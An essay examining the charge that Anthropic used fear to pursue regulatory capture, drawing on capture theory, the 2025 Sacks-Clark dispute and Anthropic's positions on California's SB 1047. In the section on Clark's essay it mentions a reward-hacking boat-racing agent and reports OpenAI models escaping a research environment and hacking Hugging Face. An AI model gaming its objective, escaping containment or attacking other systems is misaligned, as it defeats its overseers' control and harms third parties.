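# Anthropic and the Accusation of Fear-Driven Regulatory Capture

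## Regulatory capture and the company accused of it

Regulatory capture occurs when public rules, or the people who enforce them, are shaped to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, has said since its early days that its technology could be dangerous. Economists and political scientists have argued for half a century about how to tell capture from ordinary regulation, and much of the dispute over Anthropic depends on the same question.

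### Stigler's theory

The modern theory of regulatory capture dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler attacked the assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit. The phrase "regulatory capture" came from elsewhere. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used it in the article.

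Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to coerce, which no private citizen has. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hamper substitutes for its product, or fix prices. Stigler thought control over entry was usually worth more to an industry than cash, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. His example was American oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners if they had not had to share it with every new refinery.

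He also looked at how railroads had used state law against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. States set higher weight limits where farmers owned many trucks, roads were good, and rail hauls were long, since trucks threatened the railroads less over long distances.

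Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market because they have votes and friends in the legislature, which fits poorly with the popular picture of big firms using law to crush small ones. The smallest oil refineries, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the petroleum they processed, while the largest received 3.8 percent.

### What would count as proof

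Stigler was willing to read a law's purpose off its results: find who gained, and you have found what the law was for. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this far too easy. Every regulation moves income from somebody to somebody else, so a search for winners always succeeds. They define capture more narrowly, as an industry turning regulation consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and toward its own, through its own intent and action. Anyone who alleges it should supply

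- an account of the public interest, definite enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Showing that a company had a motive or benefited does not meet this standard. Older scholars often quoted an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon to be attorney general, advised a railroad president to leave the new Interstate Commerce Commission alone because the railroads could use it. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter proves only that one interested man predicted capture. The evidence is weaker still for another stock example, the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to widen the broadcast band, which later writers blamed on established stations that wanted no competition. In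 the same volume's *Conclusion*, Moss and Carpenter report that researchers who went back to the record found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also wanted the commission to refuse.

Carpenter and Moss accept that so strict a test will miss some real cases. Firms seldom write down that they mean to turn a rule against the public interest. Outsiders can read Anthropic's letters to legislators but cannot hear its private conversations with them, so finding no evidence of intent would be weaker evidence of innocence than it might seem.

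Proving capture does not settle whether to keep a rule. Moss and Carpenter call capture strong when a rule's benefits, minus its costs and the loss that capture causes, fall below the least net benefit that makes a rule worth having. The public would then do better to scrap or replace the rule. Otherwise capture is weak, meaning that the industry has skewed the rule but it is still worth keeping. An AI safety law could therefore favour Anthropic somewhat and still deserve support.

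### Strict rules or weak ones

Stigler described entry-barrier capture, in which a firm seeks strict rules because they burden rivals or newcomers more than itself. The standard American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry into the airline business and had not allowed a single new trunk airline between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article. Carpenter and Moss think this is probably the American case that comes closest to meeting their test, but even here they find the industry's intent and action hard to prove.

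In corrosive capture, an industry instead weakens rules or replaces strong ones with weak ones. For example, in the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind national banks and federally chartered thrifts. They used preemption, in which federal law overrides state law either completely or only where state law is weaker. Moss and Carpenter judge that industries now push to reduce regulation considerably more often than to expand it.

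These two kinds of capture would lead a company to act in opposite ways. A company that wants entry barriers would ask for expensive requirements, such as a licence to train large models, and resist exemptions for small firms. A company that wants weak rules would fight state bills, or support a mild federal law on condition that it preempts harsher state ones. Either company might support a transparency law, which makes AI developers publish safety procedures and report incidents but doesn't require approval of their models. The first might see it as a step toward licensing, and the second as a way to avoid tougher rules. A company's support for such a law is therefore weaker evidence of its motives than the amendments it asks for and its position on preemption.

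### Anthropic's founding and legal form

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, including Dario Amodei, now its chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its president. The siblings had left OpenAI after a dispute with its leadership. Anthropic trains frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them.

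Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to weigh the public good alongside profit. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before Anthropic's November 2026 stock market listing, describes the company's duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The 2021 charter had a slightly different aim, humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", according to documents that Willison (2026) quotes.

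*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. There is little precedent. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that few public benefit corporations trade on a stock exchange and that Anthropic was about to become the most valuable of them.

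Anthropic had conceded that its legal form was not enough. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which it published in 2023, explained that the law lets directors consider the public but does not make them answer to it. To address this, Anthropic created a trust with five trustees who had no financial stake in the company and could elect and remove directors, eventually a majority of the board.

The Trust's power over the company is open to doubt. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted four of the seven board seats as the Trust's shortly before the listing, one of them vacant. In the public company, as Ortutay describes it, the Trust fills three seats and other shareholders fill three more, with the founders holding 50.1 percent of the votes for those three. The Trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders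 will probably control. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without its trustees' agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust may restrain the company in some matters, but the founders' motives still matter because they keep most of the control.

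### Why it builds what it calls dangerous

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, Anthropic describes AI as possibly one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its own work on it "a calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others.

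Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) also makes a research argument. It holds that large models differ in kind from small ones, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human ability. Research on small models would then miss those methods and problems. The company admitted that work done for safety's sake might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems.

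The rest of the theory concerns other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and then uses competition to spread them. For example, when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that a few such messages almost always make those companies much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also accelerates the whole field.

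Amodei says that advocating public rules was part of Anthropic's plan from the start. Its lobbying is therefore a poor test of motive, because the company would ask for AI regulation whether it was sincere or seeking barriers to entry.

### The accusation as four claims

The charge of fear-driven capture is a chain:

1. Anthropic overstates the danger of AI.
2. The resulting fear moves lawmakers.
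3. The rules they write hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.
4. Anthropic intends this, or at least profits from it.

Not every critic of Anthropic relies on every step of the regulatory capture argument. A critic can believe the danger is real and still distrust the company that describes it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, an article in the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (2026) calls President Trump a fool for thinking no regulation is necessary, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

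The strongest evidence that Anthropic overstates AI's danger would be a difference between its warnings to the public and its statements to investors, whom the law forbids it to mislead. Mowshowitz finds such a difference in the S-1, which he says mentions existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot". An accuser might conclude that the company does not believe its own warnings, but Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, concludes that it wanted to sound like a normal business. The difference alone cannot show which audience heard the truth. Better evidence comes from researchers with no stake in the company and from past predictions that have since come true or failed. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before he had a company to protect, which suggests that he is sincere but not that he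 is right. Anthropic has also hedged, acknowledging in 2023 that its whole picture of rapid progress might be "completely wrongheaded".

The claim that fear moves lawmakers is a claim about cause. Bill text that follows Anthropic's proposals would support it, as would legislators who cite the company's warnings or change their votes after it lobbies. Political money is also relevant. Much of it passes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The claim weakens if lawmakers had other reasons to act, or if bills pass in a form the company opposed. The 1927 radio decision suggests that a company can push hard for a rule and change very little when voters and other interest groups want the same rule.

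A regulation can burden a company's rivals more than the company itself. Economists call this raising rivals' costs, and it can happen without any plot. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Proving a new drug safe and effective costs so much that established firms manage it far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business. A rule can therefore be useful even if its burden is uneven. For AI, the important questions are how much compliance costs relative to a developer's revenue and which developers a law covers. An exemption for small companies weakens the accusation against Anthropic but does not refute it, because some of Anthropic's rivals are large. Anthropic also openly wants other developers to adopt costlier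 safety practices, which is the purpose of the Race to the Top. The dispute is over whether those costs make the public any safer and whether Anthropic pays them too.

Accounts of regulatory capture differ on whether a company's profit is enough to establish it or whether intent must be shown. For Stigler, profit would nearly suffice, while Carpenter and Moss would reject a case that rested on it. A company can also be sincere and still profit. Economists speak of "Bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that favoured bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers for business, and a single company can be both. Internal documents would be the best evidence of intent. Without them, a pattern of lobbying would help the accusers, for instance if Anthropic supported only rules it could comply with more easily than its competitors. The best evidence against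 the accusation would be a costly signal, meaning an action that would be too expensive for a company without the motive it claims. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, made much the same point to Ortutay, saying that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

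## The October 2025 accusation and Anthropic's reply

On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, the text of a talk he had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, California. Sacks made his accusation the next day, when he attacked Clark on X in response to the essay. Within about a week, another White House adviser, two billionaire investors and Anthropic's chief executive had joined the dispute.

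### Clark's essay

Clark begins with a child who mistakes shapes in a dark bedroom for creatures, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. He says that with AI, the light goes on and the creatures are there. He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and says that some people are spending enormous sums to persuade the public otherwise.

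The optimism in the title is Clark's belief that AI will go very far, very soon. Clark was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI, and he says he came to this view reluctantly. Over more than a decade, as developers gave AI systems more computing power, he watched the systems gain new abilities, from recognizing images in 2012 to playing Go and, with the first GPT models, generating text. He saw no technical obstacle to further progress.

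Clark's fear has two main sources. One is that developers cannot reliably give a system the goals they intend. In 2016 Clark and Amodei, then colleagues at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, the program steered in circles through the same high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching fire each time, because its goal was the score. Clark sees no real difference between that boat and a language model whose training rewards it for something that only correlates with being helpful. His other worry is that AI systems had begun to write useful parts of their successors' code, although he says this was not yet self-improving AI.

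Some of Clark's imagery goes further than his evidence. He writes that the pile of clothes is beginning to move and that he is sure it is coming to life. His evidence is a set of Anthropic's own tests, in which the newly released Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed more signs of "situational awareness", sometimes behaving as if it knew what it was. He also says that such a system will "surely" come to think about how it would like to be designed, then says only that he cannot rule this out. A reader could fairly call this prose alarming. The underlying worry has held up better. Kahn reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) that OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment in July 2026 and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

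Given all this, Clark asks for surprisingly little. He wants AI companies to spend more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and the public, and he wants the public to demand information from the companies, including his own. He says people anxious about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and people anxious about AI systems with the wrong goals should force the companies to publish details about that problem. He does not name a bill or propose licences.

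The passage most useful to an accuser comes just before these requests. Clark observes that AI is becoming a subject for the general public, and that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He expects a crisis, and wants policy ideas ready and a transparency regime in place before it comes. He openly connected public alarm with stronger regulation, which gives some support to the claim that Anthropic expects fear to move lawmakers, though it isn't evidence of whose business the resulting rules would hurt.

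### What Sacks alleged

Sacks, a venture capitalist serving as the administration's AI and crypto "czar", quoted Clark's post on X and added a response, which Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

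Those two sentences contain four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Anthropic spreads fear beyond what the facts justify.
- It does so as a deliberate strategy of regulatory capture.
- It, more than anyone else, caused the wave of state AI bills.
- Those bills are harming startups.

Sacks did not name any bill or startup. Clark's essay could be relevant to the first claim and perhaps slightly to the second, but it contains nothing about the other two.

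After the columnist Lee (2025) argued in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that the company's principles explained the hostility toward it, Sacks replied that Anthropic had chosen to present itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". He denied targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Anthropic's Claude app for government use. He had also accused Anthropic of backing "the Left's vision of AI regulation", according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2025) reposted. By 20 October he was writing, in another post that Newsio carried, that the "real issue" was an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states like California".

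These later posts allege a different motive, since smuggling in "woke AI" would serve a political goal rather than protect Anthropic from competitors. Anthropic could in principle want both, but proof of left-wing sympathies would not prove a plan to shut out rivals. Hostility to the administration also fits poorly with the capture theory, at least at the federal level, because a company hoping to shape federal rules has good reason to stay friendly with the people who write them. It fits better with a strategy aimed at the states, and state law was Sacks's original complaint.

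Sacks argued that a "patchwork" of state AI rules would slow American companies in a race with China, the only other country he thought had the talent, resources and expertise to win. This argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives, since state laws would have the same effect whether the companies supporting them were cynical or sincere.

### The other critics and their interests

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts that week and extended the criticism to the AI safety movement as a whole. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Krishnan complained of an "AI safety industrial complex". Krishnan said that safety groups were using their influence in California to "sneak in" rules that would bind the whole United States, and that the safety lobby had traditionally sided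 with the left and was angry at losing influence. His complaint did not depend on Anthropic having a commercial motive.

Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in a single word. Musk runs xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic.

Part of the accusation predated Sacks's post. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that Amodei thought AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called the idea an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Huang's charge is simpler than Sacks's and easier to test, because it attributes a specific belief to one person. Huang also had money at stake, since Nvidia sells the advanced chips that AI companies depend on and Amodei was pressing Washington to tighten controls on their export to China.

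A month after Sacks's post, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same charge. Anthropic had warned of a cyberattack in which the attackers used AI, and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut took up the warning on X. LeCun told him: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun thought the warning was a way to manipulate legislators into restricting open-source models, which anyone can download and run. His accusation was more specific than Sacks's because he identified the warning, the lawmakers it would influence and the competitors who would suffer. Meta also had an interest in the matter, since it had built much of its AI strategy on giving models away.

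Nearly everyone in the dispute had an interest in its outcome. Gizmodo pointed out that Sacks had earned much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, and joked that he worried only about other people's regulatory capture. An accuser's interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make those claims false. The suspicion also extended beyond Anthropic's competitors and their investors. 404 Media noted that many critics of the AI industry also think its warnings of catastrophe serve the companies that issue them.

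### Clark's answer and Hoffman's defence

Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* relays his comments that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and, where it differed, tried to explain itself in a "substantive, fact-forward way". His reply answers the suggestion that Anthropic was an enemy of the White House, but not the claim that the company wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. Agreement with the administration would not refute that claim.

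Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock, defended Anthropic on 20 October. He called it "one of the good guys" and said that Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were trying to deploy AI "thoughtfully, safely" and for the benefit of society. He did not include Musk's xAI in that list. He wrote that other labs plainly disregarded safety, and mentioned "bots that sometimes go full-fascist".

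Hoffman disclosed in the same exchange that Greylock had invested in Anthropic. He had also been an early investor in OpenAI and still held shares, so he or his firm had money in at least two of the four companies he praised. In his post, he vouched for the companies' character but did not discuss what state laws would cost a startup or whether Anthropic's warnings were accurate. Sacks did not discuss those subjects either. He called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Hoffman replied that Sacks had evidently not read the post.

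Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, had spent years weighing corporate claims. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), he judged Clark and Amodei to be sincere, writing that they "aren't faking it". He thought the accusation was convenient for rival companies and for the White House officials who wanted AI to move faster. In his view, the two sides disagreed about the technology itself. Sacks saw gradual improvement in a competitive market, while Clark thought it was too early to rule out systems that improve themselves.

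Albergotti's impression is only one reporter's, and the employees' sincerity would not by itself settle the accusation. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were truly worried but still called the company's mission hypocritical, because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem while it goes on building AI. Sacks's word "strategy" implies a plan, but if Shapira is right, Anthropic could benefit from fear without anyone there having planned to.

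### Amodei's statement of 21 October

Amodei replied at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), where he set out to correct what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policy positions. He did not name Sacks or use the phrase "regulatory capture".

Amodei spent much of the statement answering the charge that Anthropic was the administration's foe. He listed a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and the use of Claude on classified networks. Anthropic had also publicly praised Trump's AI Action Plan, supported his efforts to expand energy supply, and appointed former senior Trump officials to its advisory council. Amodei quoted Vice President JD Vance, who had said that AI would probably both help and hurt people and that the country should maximise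 the good and minimise the bad. Amodei wrote that this "perfectly captures our view".

Amodei's list answers the charge of hostility fairly well, but it is selective. He left out his own sharper remarks, such as a comparison of Trump to a "feudal warlord" that Nolan mentions. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) described Anthropic as under pressure to do damage control, but found that it had kept to its existing positions. The list neither proves nor disproves the charge of regulatory capture, because a company that wanted to shape regulation for its own benefit would also seek federal contracts and hire people who knew the officials in charge.

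On state law, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had opposed "a single proposed amendment" to Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. The amendment would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws without setting federal rules in their place, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Amodei said Anthropic preferred one national standard, but AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, so the company had supported SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The Senate vote shows that many people with no stake in Anthropic wanted to leave states free to act, but it doesn't show who was behind the bills that the states then considered. Amodei didn't estimate his company's part in those bills or directly answer Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible".

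Amodei gave two replies to the claim about startups. First, SB 53 exempts companies with annual gross revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said that Anthropic had supported this exemption and proposed an early version of it. This is his best point, because outsiders can check it against the text of the law. If the exemption works as he describes, a young company does not bear the bill's direct costs. His reply does not address what happens to a company that grows past the threshold, and the exemption does not help competitors that are already large.

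Second, Amodei argued that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic, which counted tens of thousands of them among its customers. That is true of startups that pay Anthropic to build products on Claude, such as legal or medical tools. But startups that train their own models compete with Anthropic, and those that build on free open-source models are lost sales. Rules that burdened this second group could bring Anthropic more business from the first. Sacks's phrase "the startup ecosystem" and Amodei's reply both cover the two groups.

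Amodei answered the argument about China by writing that the danger to American leadership was the sale of American chips to Chinese data centres, and that one state law for the largest companies mattered much less. He added that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to refuse its services to Chinese-controlled companies, and that this cost it significant revenue, though he gave no figure. He answered the charge of "woke AI" with outside research, including a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its major competitors' models. He conceded that no company's model was balanced in every answer.

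Amodei's statement contained little to change the mind of someone who believed the two central claims in Sacks's post of 14 October, about fear and intent. Amodei did not defend the accuracy of Anthropic's warnings, beyond saying that the company believed in "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". This may have been tactical, because a long defence of Clark's fears would have been out of place in a document meant to show how much Anthropic and the White House agreed on. On motive, he appealed to Anthropic's mission and its status as a public benefit corporation, neither of which is much use to a reader who doubts its word.

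### The argument resumes in 2026

In August 2026, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that several people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, called this "hubristic" and repeated the accusation of regulatory capture. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called Baker's second-hand account "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks later said that Amodei himself had not directly denied it.

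Amodei responded to the rest in a long post on X, which Kahn summarises. He wrote that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to assume all regulation slows technology and ends in capture, while people elsewhere see regulation as a check on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple, because a rule's effect depends on what it requires. He said Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow frontier companies, including itself, and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it had favoured exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or applied only to the most advanced models.

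Amodei's 2025 statement made no argument of this kind. A rule that spared newcomers and burdened the leaders would be the opposite of entry-barrier capture. He also helped his critics by admitting that he believes AI naturally concentrates economic power, because training and running strong models takes so much computing power. He thinks open-source models only partly solve this. If he is right, a few companies will dominate with or without regulation, and it will be hard to say how much of their dominance any law caused.

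Sacks replied that a regulatory agency, "a DMV for AI", would make models wait for approval while China carried on without such limits. He described the disagreement as between a man who thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute" and people who think it is too powerful to centralise. Exempting small firms does not fully meet this objection, because an agency that reviewed only the most advanced models would still decide who could release them, and a newcomer would need its approval as soon as its models were good enough to threaten the leading firms.

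Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he granted that big chains probably find those rules easier to follow. The comparison supports the view that a rule can favour large firms somewhat and still be worth having. It is less reassuring about competition in AI, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model.

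Amodei has also said that he has read public choice economics, which explains political decisions by the self-interest of those who make and influence them, and that he thinks the capture charge is misapplied to AI. The August post offers an argument for this view, which is that the charge fails if the rules burden the leading companies and spare their smaller rivals. The theory also applies to industries whose products are dangerous. Peltzman's example is drug regulation, which addresses a real danger and still favours established firms. And since small firms have political allies, as Stigler described, lawmakers might exempt startups from an AI law regardless of what Anthropic wanted. Amodei's claim that Anthropic itself proposed an early version of the California exemption therefore matters more than the exemption's existence.

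## Anthropic's positions on state AI laws

By October 2025, when Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy", the company had taken public positions on two major California bills. It had asked legislators to weaken SB 1047 in 2024 and endorsed the milder SB 53 in 2025, days before the bill passed. Anthropic later became more active in other states and began to back stricter rules.

### The original SB 1047

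Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, which in California means that they promoted it from outside the legislature. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) describes the bill as it stood in June, a month before Anthropic proposed its changes.

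The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. No known model was that large. Wiener wanted to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm and name the tests that would establish this. Before release, the developer had to assess the finished model and add safeguards, and could not release it if it still posed an unreasonable risk. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so it did not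 require a kill switch in copies others had downloaded.

A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would review developers' annual certifications, accredit auditors and, from 2027, set the compute threshold. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to it. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later violations. After a harm or an imminent threat, a court could also award damages or order the developer to shut down or delete the model.

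Other parts of the bill had less to do with catastrophes. They required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and required both cloud companies and developers to publish uniform prices.

From 2028, the bill would have required developers to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. This is fairly close to a licence, though the committee called the bill's requirements "not onerous" and denied that they amounted to licensing. If Anthropic wanted barriers to entry, it had a reason to support the bill.

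### What Anthropic asked legislators to change

In a letter on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written, but promised to support it if legislators made all of its proposed changes.

Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to penalise a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months writing the Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that state officials with no experience of building frontier models would probably do worse.

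Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each company would write and publish its own protocol, and the state would punish companies that failed to publish one or made false statements. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker should not be liable when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because the maker could not have prevented it, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse.

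This approach has a serious weakness. Anthropic wrote that the approach should appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril", but a catastrophe would mostly harm other people. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it least from risking the largest disasters.

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. His list and a second letter from Anthropic show what happened to most of the company's fifteen requests.

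| Anthropic's request | The bill after 15 August |
|---|---|
| Allow enforcement before any harm only for a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Mostly. Penalties now required harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still seek court orders under the whole bill |
| Count the quality of a company's protocol when judging whether it took reasonable care | Yes |
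| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly. An existing state agency took over its main duties, and the board above it grew from five members to nine |
| Drop the uniform pricing rule | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large buyers of cloud computing | No |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | No |
| Demand less exact and repeatable test plans | Partly. Developers had to specify tests before release instead of before training |
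| Remove wording that might block outside testing of an untested model | Not in Calvin's list |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Yes |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence work from "critical harms", and remove a vague catch-all | Not in Calvin's list |
| Have companies publish an edited protocol instead of filing it with the state | Partly. They also had to send it to the attorney general, who could demand the full text |
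| Remove whistleblower duties that applied to contractors | Partly. Contractors could use the developer's reporting system |
| Cover firms that adapt another company's model only if they spend $10 million or 10 percent of its original cost, whichever is greater | Mostly. The threshold became $10 million |
| Replace deletion of a dangerous model with secure storage | Partly. The bill no longer named deletion as a remedy |
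| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No |

Legislators restricted penalties more than Anthropic had asked. The company would have let the state immediately punish a false statement about a protocol. According to Calvin, the amended bill allowed penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat.

Almost all of the fifteen requests would have reduced the burden on developers or the power of the state. A company trying to keep out newcomers would be unlikely to ask to abolish the regulator, or to let officials raise the compute threshold so that the law covered fewer models. If the letter is evidence of capture, it is evidence of corrosive capture, in which industry weakens rules. Some requests plainly suited Anthropic, such as keeping its prices private and narrowing its employees' right to report it. The liability clause is harder to classify, because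 it exposed Anthropic to lawsuits but could have been worse for a company such as Meta, which gave its models away and had less control over how people used them.

### The guarded letter and the veto

Wiener told TechCrunch that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had met Anthropic's core concerns (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). In a 21 August letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the new version was about halfway between the original and its own proposal. The company believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but said it was not certain.

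Anthropic liked that the amended bill would require companies to adopt protocols and be honest about them, and that it would base a developer's liability partly on how good its protocol was. It also liked that both rules would push companies to study how to reduce risk. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and the new arrangements for auditors, which it found hard to interpret. It thought the burden on companies like itself was manageable.

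Anthropic also told Newsom what it thought any law on frontier models should contain. It listed transparency first but warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak safety plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted "harder incentives", such as liability or regulated insurance. It thought detailed government rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once people knew more about what worked.

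The Assembly passed the amended bill by 49 votes to 15 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*), and the Senate then approved it by 29 to 9. Some Democrats in Congress remained opposed. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

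Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored where people used a model and imposed strict standards on even basic functions. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and he said a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

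### Amodei's version of events

In December 2026, Amodei defended this history in a long post on X, replying to a critic who shared his concern about AI safety. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on the news site Phoenix (凤凰网), includes the full post in Chinese.

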